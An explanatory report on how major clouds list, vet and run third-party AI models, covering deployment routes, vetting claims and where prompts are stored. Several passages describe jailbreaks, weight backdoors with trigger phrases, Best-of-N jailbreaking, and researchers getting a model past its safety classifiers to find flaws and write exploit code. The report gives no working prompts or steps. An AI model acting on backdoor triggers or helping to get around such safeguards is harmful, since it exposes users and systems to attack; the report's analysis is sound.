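# How cloud platforms host and vet third-party AI models

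## How cloud platforms offer models made by other companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out AI models much as they rent out storage and computing time. Their catalogues are Microsoft Foundry Models (formerly Azure AI Foundry), Amazon Bedrock (part of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google's Model Garden. Many of the models come from other companies. Since early 2025, a growing number have come from China, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax's M2 and Z.ai's GLM.

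Each of these entries involves at least two firms. The developer trained the model, and the host runs it on its own machines and sells access to it. For an open model, the host may need only a public download from the developer, so a customer can use a Chinese model without dealing with a Chinese company.

### Weights, inference and open release

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned, as the law professor Sharma explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.1 has 685 billion weights, according to Amazon. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put its download size at 1.56 terabytes.

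Inference is the use of the finished model. A serving program loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and splits the customer's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the weights to score every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The developer has no part in this. The weights do not change as customers use the model. They are only numbers, so any network connection must come from the software around them or from a tool that the customer has let the model operate.

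In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's files on a public site, usually Hugging Face, under a licence. AWS Deployment Reference's *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a guide on an AWS staff site that isn't part of the official documentation, lists what Bedrock needs from customers who bring their own model: the weights in safetensors format, a configuration file that names the model's architecture, and the tokenizer files, which define how to split text. A serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, both free, can then run the model. The release usually doesn't include the training data, so outsiders can't look up what the model learned from.

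Whoever has the files can copy them, run them and keep them forever, as Sharma points out. Permission to sell access comes from the licence, and Moonshot has been narrowing its own. With Kimi K2, in July 2025, it took the very permissive MIT licence and added one condition, which Willison quotes: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars of monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence goes further. Large businesses that sell "Model as a Service" need a separate agreement with Moonshot. So "anyone may host it" is no longer quite true of K3, and the exception seems aimed at exactly the big clouds. (Meta's licence for its Llama models has a restrictive commercial clause too.)

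The weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 take up 4,892 gigabytes, and according to AWS Deployment Reference, no single AWS virtual server can hold them. A company may have the right to run such a model but no realistic way to do so alone, so access to hardware is a large part of what it pays a host for.

### Four routes to the same model

People can use a model like Kimi or DeepSeek in several ways, and mixing these up causes a lot of confusion about data. Kimi K3 is a convenient example because it is available in all of these ways.

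The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app. When a person types into Kimi.com, Moonshot runs the model and stores the conversation on systems it controls or has chosen. A programmer would instead use Moonshot's API, which lets other software send text to the model and get text back. This text also goes to Moonshot, but the API is priced separately. For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026).

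A developer's own apps and API may be the only routes to a new model for a while. SemiAnalysis dates K3's launch in Moonshot's apps and API to 16 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days no outside company could host the model from a public copy. K3.1 Pro was likewise available on Moonshot's services in October, when Moonshot had promised the weights for 4 November but not yet released them.

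With serverless deployment, the host loads the weights onto its own machines and customers pay per unit of text. AWS says customers can use a model this way without setting up infrastructure, hosting weights or operating the serving software. It also commits not to share inputs or outputs with model developers, according to Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model*. The host chooses the copy of the weights, the serving program and its settings, and the customer sees only the model's output.

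Managed compute moves some of those choices to the customer. The model runs on virtual machines dedicated to one customer, who normally pays for them even when the model is idle. An AWS post, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, explains how to set this up for K3 with AWS's SageMaker HyperPod and Elastic Kubernetes Service. Microsoft offers an equivalent for models from Hugging Face and lets customers choose the GPU type and how capacity grows with demand, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026). Customers who use managed compute can in principle determine exactly which files are running and examine them, but they also take on more of the work of patching software and filtering content.

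AWS Deployment Reference lists six ways to run an open model on AWS and warns that people constantly confuse them. One of them, Custom Model Import, lets a customer upload weights for Bedrock to run on demand, but only if the model's architecture is on a closed list. In the guide's August 2026 check, K3's architecture was not on the list, but an older Moonshot model, Kimi-Dev-72B, could qualify because Moonshot had built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

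### How Chinese models entered the catalogues

Microsoft was the first platform to offer DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It added R1 to its catalogue of more than 1,800 models on 29 January 2025. In *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, Microsoft announced that the model was available through a serverless endpoint with a content filter on by default.

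Amazon had also opened R1 to AWS customers in January, and in March 2025 it made the model fully managed on Bedrock. AWS later claimed in *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* that it was the first cloud to deliver R1 "in a serverless way". That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's post from two months before the Bedrock launch, unless the claim depends on the words that follow, "fully managed, generally available". "Serverless" and "managed" are also sales terms, and a customer cannot assume that two hosts mean the same thing by them.

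Bedrock then added models in batches. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025) dates the addition of four Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 18 September 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) followed on 2 December. Only four of those 18 were Chinese (two from Qwen, one each from MiniMax and Moonshot), while seven came from the French company Mistral. All six models in the next batch came from Chinese developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), dated 10 February, lists two versions of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 and one model each from Alibaba (Qwen3 Coder Next), Moonshot (Kimi K2.5), DeepSeek (V3.2) and MiniMax (M2.1).

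That makes 24 models in ten weeks. AWS credits a new serving system, Project Mantle, with making it simpler and faster to add models. Microsoft was also quick. DeepSeek created the public repositories for its V4 models on 22 April 2026, and eight days later *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2026) announced the smaller one for Microsoft's catalogue. Unless the hosts had access to the files before release, they can complete any checks they make before a listing in about a week.

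### Where Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 stand

K3 reached Microsoft's customers even sooner, by 30 July, three days after the weights came out, but Microsoft does not run it. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks AI, a company that specialises in serving open models, supplies the serving software and computing capacity. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". Customer data goes outside Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's commitments about where Foundry processes data do not apply, so the customer must decide whether that is acceptable.

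A buyer could easily miss this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Microsoft's catalogue lists twice. The model listed as *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* is "Direct from Azure", managed by Microsoft, with a single licence and "no third-party dependencies". The visible difference in the second listing, *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, is the prefix "FW". That version runs through Fireworks on the same terms as K3, and the text leaves Microsoft's systems.

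Amazon took longer to offer K3. AWS Deployment Reference reported that on 12 August 2026 Bedrock's managed catalogue had neither K3 nor V4, and that its latest Kimi and DeepSeek models were K2.5 and V3.2. Bedrock added K3 on 18 September, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*, a Vietnamese report of AWS's announcement. All customers can use K3, under the same access controls, encryption and auditing as Bedrock's proprietary models. It is available in every Bedrock region through cross-region inference, so Bedrock may process a request in a different region from the one that received it.

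Money probably explains part of the delay. In August, The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On 21 September, 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a short item for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that a usage-based revenue share had taken effect with the Bedrock listing. The item gives no percentage, cites no confirmation from AWS and names no other overseas host. If the report is right, Moonshot presumably learns how much Bedrock's customers use K3, though it need not see anything they write.

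| Model | Catalogue | Who runs it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Microsoft Foundry | Fireworks | Available since July 2026; data leaves Microsoft's systems |
| Kimi K3 | Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Available since 18 September 2026; reported revenue share with Moonshot |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Microsoft Foundry, "Direct from Azure" | Microsoft | Single licence, no third party |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Microsoft Foundry, "FW" entry | Fireworks | Data leaves Microsoft's systems |
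| DeepSeek V4 | Amazon Bedrock, managed catalogue | n/a | Absent on 12 August 2026 |

A table like this goes out of date quickly. The US government has been considering measures against American companies that host Chinese models, and in October Farrell (2026) reported a ban in its own agencies in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*.

### Four separate risks

People who ask whether a hosted Chinese model is "safe" may be worried about any of four things, and each involves a different kind of evidence.

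The most familiar worry is that data will reach the developer, a government with power over the developer, or a subcontractor the customer never noticed. Hosting an open model on an American cloud greatly reduces the first two risks, since inference needs no contact with the developer. The Fireworks entries show that it may also give another party access to the data. Contracts and records of data flow are evidence of where data goes, but they can't show that the model itself is safe, because a model on a completely isolated machine can still give dangerous or dishonest answers.

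Malicious code is an ordinary software problem. Someone hides a hostile program in a model's files, or in the software that serves them, and it runs when the host loads the model. Scanners look for executable instructions, but they don't check what the weights will make the model write or where the host sends the customer's text.

A model may also comply with harmful requests, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or writing code to attack a computer network. When Microsoft listed DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1, it noted that researchers had found the model scored below others on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and it suggested that customers run independent evaluations. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Even a model that refuses every request on such a benchmark could come in an infected file, run on a service that stores prompts in the wrong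 country, or misbehave on inputs the benchmark doesn't cover.

A third-party model's weights may carry a slant, such as a one-sided account of Chinese politics, or a weight backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might write sound code except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers can look for slant by asking about contested subjects and for backdoors by trying likely triggers. Even if they do this thoroughly, they still need other checks to find hostile code in the model's files, trace the customer's data and measure how the model responds when a user openly asks for help with a crime.

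## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google say they check before listing a model

When Microsoft listed DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, it told customers that the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. Microsoft said the work included automated assessments of the model's behaviour and "extensive security reviews". It did not say how many prompts the testers tried, what kinds of harm they looked for, how often R1 complied, or what result would have kept it out of the catalogue, all of which a buyer would need to know to judge the claim.

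The hosts' other statements aren't much longer, so the wording matters. A claim that seems to cover the whole catalogue may apply to only a few models, and an apparent safety check may only be advice that the customer should run one.

### Microsoft's scans and expert reviews

Microsoft gave more detail in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, a post on its security blog. The post treats a model as software running in a virtual machine, with no special ability to break out. Attackers already try to escape from Azure's virtual machines every day, so Azure's defences assume that whatever runs there may be hostile. This is a good argument that a bad model won't compromise Microsoft's systems, but it is less reassuring for customers worried about the model's answers.

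Microsoft also scans models before release, but only those it calls "our highest-visibility models". It checks them for malware, software vulnerabilities, signs of backdoors and tampering with the model's files, and notes the scan on the model's page in the catalogue, called its model card. Microsoft doesn't define "highest-visibility" or say how many of the catalogue's more than 1,900 entries qualify, so it's safest to assume that it hasn't scanned an obscure model unless the card shows otherwise. Anyone who wanted to slip a malicious model into the catalogue would presumably choose a less prominent one, though it makes sense to start with the models most people use.

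R1 got a deeper review than this. Microsoft says that for especially prominent models, teams of experts "tear apart the software", which includes reading source code and having red teams attack the system. When Microsoft published the post, model cards had no label for this review, so customers couldn't tell which other models had received it. Reading source code is of limited use because, although a model release may contain some code, the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, which nobody can read like a program.

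Microsoft reminds security professionals that "no scans can detect all malicious action". It says their trust in a model should come partly from intermediaries like Microsoft, but above all from their own view of the company that supplied it. This is sensible advice for ordinary software, but it leaves many customers who want a Chinese open model without an answer, because they went to Microsoft when they didn't know how far to trust DeepSeek.

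### The two tiers in Foundry

Microsoft divides the Foundry catalogue into two tiers and makes different promises about each, according to its documentation for the older "classic" Foundry portal, as of April 2026.

The smaller tier is "models sold directly by Azure", and the "Direct from Azure" label on DeepSeek V4 Pro refers to this tier. Microsoft says it has evaluated these models and puts them through an internal review based on its Responsible AI standards. It also promises documentation and "transparency reports" that describe a model's risks and limitations and what Microsoft or the developer has done to reduce the risks.

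Microsoft classes all other models, the vast majority of the catalogue, as "models from partners and community". It says these are "typically validated by providers themselves", meaning the companies and groups that supply the models. Microsoft contributes guidelines for integration.

How thoroughly a model in Microsoft's partner tier has been tested can vary widely by developer. The tier includes the Claude models from Anthropic, an American developer with its own safety researchers, along with hundreds of models from the Hugging Face hub. A small group that uploads a model to Hugging Face may have tested little beyond whether it runs. The tiers mainly indicate who sells and supports a model. A partner model isn't necessarily riskier than one Microsoft sells, but the customer has to find out what testing the developer did.

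The same model can also have two listings with different promises, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does. Microsoft says it evaluates the version it sells directly. If Fireworks runs the same weights, Microsoft's findings about the model's answers should largely apply to the Fireworks version too, but its findings about the serving software won't, because Fireworks uses its own.

For every model in the catalogue, customers remain responsible for reading the model card, choosing a suitable model and adding safeguards such as Microsoft's content filter. The filter is on by default for language models in serverless deployments, but only when the customer calls the model through Microsoft's own Model Inference API. Customers who use a different API or deploy on managed compute have to set up the filter themselves.

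### Kimi K3.1 Pro and other recent listings

Microsoft's claims about R1 were vague, but its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it listed on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention red teaming, safety evaluations or scans at all. In that announcement, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes to Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft (2026) relied on Moonshot's own benchmark results and advised developers to try the model on their own tasks to assess its quality, reliability and cost per successful task.

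A few days later, Microsoft (2026) announced a second version that runs through Fireworks. This announcement includes three scores reported by the developer, for coding, financial analysis and 3D design, but again nothing on safety. Neither announcement links to a transparency report.

Microsoft may still have run tests, because it appears to sell the first version directly and says it evaluates the models it sells that way. But Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on 4 November, a day before the listing. Unless Microsoft got the weights early, it either finished any review in about a day or continued it after customers could use the model.

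In November 2026, another outside company, Baseten, announced that it would serve the open models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two versions of GLM 5.3 on Foundry, initially as a public preview. Its press release covers speed, data retention and administrator controls, but not whether Baseten or Microsoft tested how the models behave. Customers pay for the service as "first-party Foundry consumption", so they can't tell from the bill who, if anyone, reviewed the model.

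### Amazon's scans and its advice to customers

Amazon says more about containing models than about testing them. The most specific statement is in an article on the company's re:Post site by Mojgan Toth, an AWS account manager, who writes that "model containers undergo vulnerability scanning". A container is the package of software that loads and serves the model, and a vulnerability scan typically checks such software for known flaws.

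Bedrock also enforces network isolation on its containers to stop them from sending out customers' data. Hostile code that got past the scan would have trouble contacting whoever wrote it. This is useful protection against data theft, but neither the scan nor the isolation tests how the model responds to prompts.

Toth spends most of the article explaining how an organisation can restrict DeepSeek's models. An administrator can write a policy that stops employees from calling them on Bedrock, or set up a private catalogue of approved models. These controls don't cover DeepSeek models that someone has imported or is running directly on a rented AWS server.

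For tests of behaviour, Amazon points customers to its own tools. When AWS made R1 fully managed in March 2025, it "strongly" recommended using Guardrails, Bedrock's content filter, and Bedrock's model evaluation features, according to Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails*. The automatic evaluations measure qualities such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and human evaluators can rate relevance, style or fit with a brand's voice. None of these directly measures whether R1 will help someone plan a cyberattack. Customers can test for that with their own questions, but they have to know which questions to ask.

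AWS presents newer models in much the same way. In December 2025, it said it expands its selection by monitoring customers' needs and advances in technology. Two months later, it introduced six Chinese models by citing their performance and low running costs. When AWS mentions safety, it tends to mean the platform's safety. With DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, it credited Bedrock's "robust guardrails and comprehensive tooling". Customers could reasonably conclude that Amazon vets only the service and that vetting the model is up to them.

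Amazon studies models closely when choosing them to defend its own systems. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Schmidt says, "We look at each major model and release in depth". Amazon also considers speed and cost in that choice, which is separate from deciding which models to offer on Bedrock.

Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers of any major cloud company should think about independent assurance when one company supplies the infrastructure for AI agents, the software that runs them and the security controls. Her point applies just as well to a host that makes money from a model and is the only party to have reviewed it.

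### The claims side by side

The table shows what each host claims and how much evidence it provides. Google's row is blank, but that isn't evidence that Google tests less than the others.

| Host | Claim | Models covered | Method | Results | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Red teaming, automated assessments, security reviews | DeepSeek R1 | Broad types of test only | None in the announcement | None |
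| Microsoft | Scans before release | "Highest-visibility models" | Four types of scan | Model card shows that a scan took place | None |
| Microsoft | Internal review | Models sold directly by Azure | Refers to Responsible AI standards | Promises transparency reports | None |
| Microsoft | Safety tests and compliance checks | Grok 4 | No details in the announcement | Refers to model card and promises safety scores | None |
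| Microsoft | "Typically validated by providers themselves" | Partner and community models | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | None |
| Amazon | Vulnerability scans and network isolation | Model containers on Bedrock | Names the measures only | None | None |
| Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Microsoft also publishes benchmark scores for selected models on Foundry's leaderboards. Customers can't tell from these scores what Microsoft's red team found, or how bad a score would have to be for Microsoft to refuse a listing.

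### Grok 4

Microsoft's tests appear to have delayed its release of Grok 4 in the summer of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced the model days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models as soon as they come out, but it did not announce that it was offering Grok 4 at launch.

Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4 throughout July, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025), which relayed reporting by The Verge. An unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview instead of opening the model to all Foundry customers.

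Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says the company had worked with xAI over the previous month on "responsible design" and had put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". The post doesn't mention the July results or explain what had changed since. xAI may have retrained the model, or Microsoft may have decided that the content filter it turned on by default was enough. Microsoft did warn customers that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model" and told them to add their own checks.

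If the unnamed source is right, Microsoft's red teaming can affect a launch, though its announcements about Chinese models don't show this. But Grok was an unusual case. It had just caused a public scandal, so Microsoft had good reason to examine it closely, and xAI was willing to work on the problems for a month. The developer of an open model may have no part in the listing. Delaying the listing also achieves less, since customers can get the same weights from another host.

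### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a model off the market after Amazon reported a problem with it. The details of the case give little support to the idea that a host's tests can stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to a small group of trusted partners because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

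On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had got around those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

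At 5:21 pm on Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

Anthropic later gave the fullest account of what Amazon had found, though it had an interest in playing the findings down. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

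Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in total, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a Chinese model could already do what had just triggered export controls on an American one. An administration official nevertheless told Axios that the government didn't consider other models national security threats because none surpassed Mythos.

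Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions any defender would and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. But David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in remarks quoted by IBTimes UK that a credible partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or remove the model.

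It isn't clear whether Amazon's tests were related to offering the model on Bedrock. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback, but Amazon may also have been testing on its own initiative. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon had taken its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's motives are also hard to judge, since it is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier as well as a competitor.

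The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By November, Bedrock was offering the next version, Fable 5.2.

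We can learn little from the Fable 5 case about vetting before a listing. Anthropic had to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so all three had offered it before the suspension. Amazon raised its concerns two days after the launch, and the model came down because of a government order to the developer. The case does show that researchers at a big host can find a way around a model's safeguards within days, and that informed people can disagree widely about whether such a finding matters.

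Anthropic says the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and it has started drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The lack of a shared scale may be part of the reason hosts don't publish pass marks, since a host that wanted to publish one for cyberattacks today would have to invent its own scale.

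### Does "reviewed" mean "safe"?

A customer who reads that Microsoft reviewed R1 will probably conclude that it is safe to use. That follows only if the tests covered the harm the customer cares about, R1 did well on them, and Microsoft would have refused to list it if it had done badly.

There is little public evidence that hosts turn models away. Microsoft listed DeepSeek-R1-0528 despite its weak safety scores, so a poor result doesn't necessarily keep a model out. Microsoft eventually listed even Grok 4.

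Suppose a host reviews 100 models, 20 of which are unsafe for a particular customer's purpose (the numbers are invented). If the host rejects half of the unsafe models and no good ones, it lists 90 models, of which 10 (11%) are unsafe. If it rejects 18 of the unsafe models instead, 2 of the 82 listed models (about 2%) are unsafe. If it tests every model but lists them all anyway, 20% are unsafe. In all three cases the host can truthfully say that every model in its catalogue has undergone a safety evaluation, so a customer can't tell from that statement alone what share of the models are unsafe.

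How much assurance a review provides depends on the risk, because a scan is far more likely to find ordinary malware than a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft concedes that no scan can catch everything. In a 2026 letter published by his office, Republican senator Tom Cotton warns that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

Microsoft gives no reason for leaving the results out of its R1 announcement and its security post. Amazon's spokesperson said the company was staying quiet about Fable 5 because it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments, but this wouldn't explain silence about routine tests of the models on Bedrock. Hosts may worry that detailed results would teach people how to break a model, or that developers would object.

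The first worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. In its account of Fable 5, Anthropic described what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, named other models that could do the same and said how often the new classifier blocks the technique. It did this without printing the prompts. Microsoft could publish a similar summary for R1, listing the types of harm it tested for and how often the model complied.

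## Where prompts and answers are processed, stored and read

Cloud companies sell "data residency", a commitment about the country or region in which they store or process a customer's data. This commitment doesn't guarantee confidentiality, though buyers often assume it does. A customer with a confidential document also needs to know where the machines that run the model are, where any copy of the text is stored afterwards, who can read that copy, and which governments can order someone to hand it over.

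Where a prompt is processed does not determine whether it is stored or who can read it. A prompt might be sent from Germany to a data centre in Virginia, processed there for two seconds and deleted without a copy being kept. Another might stay in Sweden throughout, while the host keeps a copy for 30 days and lets its staff read it. A company whose only rule is that data must not leave the EU would reject the Virginia arrangement and accept the Swedish one, although more people can read its text under the Swedish one.

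### How a host runs a model without its developer

In the security post that describes its scans, Microsoft says it hosts its AI platforms entirely on its own servers, with "no runtime connections to the model providers". It also says it does not share customers' content with developers or use it to train shared models.

The host of an open-weight model runs its own copy of the weights. When a customer sends a prompt, the host's servers check the customer's identity, run any content filter, pass the text to the GPUs and send back the answer. None of these steps depends on the model's developer, so a hosted DeepSeek model would keep working if DeepSeek closed down.

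Cloud platforms can also host closed models without showing customers' prompts to the developer. For Bedrock, the developer delivers its model and serving software to AWS, which copies both into accounts that only Amazon's Bedrock team can access. This arrangement let Anthropic sell Claude through Bedrock for years without seeing what customers wrote.

Encryption protects text on the network and on disk, but the host's serving program has to work on readable text. AWS says Bedrock uses "zero operator access", a design meant to give its staff no technical way to look at customers' data, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for some models.

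A host can also agree to send text elsewhere. Microsoft's claim, made when DeepSeek R1 arrived, no longer applies to its whole catalogue, because the Fireworks listings send data outside Microsoft's systems and Anthropic operates the Claude models in Foundry. The claim still applies to serverless deployments that Microsoft hosts itself, where it acts as the "data processor", the EU legal term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions.

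### Global, zonal and regional deployment

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, such as AWS's Stockholm Region. GPUs are scarce and demand is uneven, so hosts prefer to send each request to whichever region has spare capacity. Customers with strict rules about location have to give up some of that flexibility, and sometimes access to a newer model.

Microsoft offers global, data-zone and regional processing for serverless models, though not all three for every model. Regional processing uses GPUs in the region the customer picked. A data zone covers either the United States or the EU, and Azure may use any suitable region inside it. A global deployment lets Azure use any region in the world that runs the model. Azure still keeps any stored text in the customer's chosen geography, so a company with a global deployment in Sweden could have its prompts answered in Texas while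 any saved copies remained in Europe.

On Bedrock, in-region inference keeps the computing in the Region that the customer calls, while cross-region inference lets AWS move it to another. The customer chooses between them through the model's identifier, where a prefix such as "us", "eu" or "global" sets which Regions may process a request. The Japanese consultancy Classmethod tested Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 and found that the "us" version could send requests to Virginia, Ohio or Oregon (*利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた*, 2026).

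Programmers can easily choose worldwide processing by accident. The sample code in AWS's launch post for Fable 5 used the "global" prefix, so a programmer who pasted it in would have permitted processing anywhere AWS ran the model. For models that require storage, the prefix also affects where the text is stored, because AWS keeps it in the Region that handled the request.

### One confidential prompt

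Suppose a lawyer in Munich wants a summary of an unsigned takeover agreement that names the buyer, the price and two executives who will lose their jobs.

If a lawyer outside China pastes an agreement into DeepSeek's own app, DeepSeek receives it. The company's 2025 privacy policy said that it stored users' data on servers in China, so DeepSeek can read the agreement and Chinese law governs the copy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for an investigation or for national security. Officials could use these laws to demand the lawyer's prompt, though the laws are not evidence that they have ever made such a demand. If they did, she probably wouldn't find out, and she would have little chance of contesting it.

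European regulators have acted against DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said DeepSeek hadn't shown that German users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's. Neither action makes it unlawful for a European company to run DeepSeek's weights in a data centre in Stockholm.

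Now suppose the lawyer's firm uses the Microsoft-run version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Azure, with a global deployment. The agreement goes to Microsoft, which may process it in any region that has the model. DeepSeek receives nothing. Microsoft may keep a copy if its abuse monitoring applies. If the firm picks the listing with the "FW" prefix by mistake, the agreement goes to Fireworks instead.

When the firm calls a DeepSeek model on Bedrock in-region in Stockholm, the text stays in Sweden while the model processes it and generates the summary. DeepSeek again receives nothing. AWS lists the models whose prompts it stores to detect abuse, and the list includes no DeepSeek models. If a lasting copy exists, the firm most likely made it by turning on Bedrock's logging of prompts and answers.

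So far, the developer of a Chinese model gets the agreement only if the lawyer uses the developer's own service. In June 2026, the developer of an American model got much more generous terms on Bedrock.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock

AWS's documents confirm press reports that customers had to share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock. In the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, a guide to Bedrock's storage settings, both models required a setting called provider_data_share. Under this setting, AWS would share prompts and answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days "for trust and safety purposes".

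In the launch post, AWS also said that Anthropic required human review and would apply the 30-day rule to future models of similar capability. AWS warned that customers' data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Other statements from the same launch seem to conflict with this. AWS (2026) told customers in a separate notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure", and according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data from Bedrock "stays in AWS".

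Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* suggests how both accounts could be true. The text might be stored on Amazon's systems while Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. If so, the Munich firm would have kept its promise about where the agreement was but not about who could see it.

Anthropic had a reason to want the data. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless or fail, so a system that deletes every request immediately can't detect the pattern. Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic also says it doesn't train on business customers'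 data without permission.

Many customers objected anyway. The security researcher Chris Farris, who wrote the Securosis critique, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between companies and developers. Anthropic had now become a "sub-processor", another company with access to personal data, so customers would have to revise contracts and reconsider the legal basis for their work. A German practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) called the terms "a deal breaker".

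Microsoft sells Claude but reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Reuters reported this, citing The Verge's sources, in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which CNA carried. Reuters also noted that Anthropic kept text for up to two years if its classifiers flagged a breach of its usage policy.

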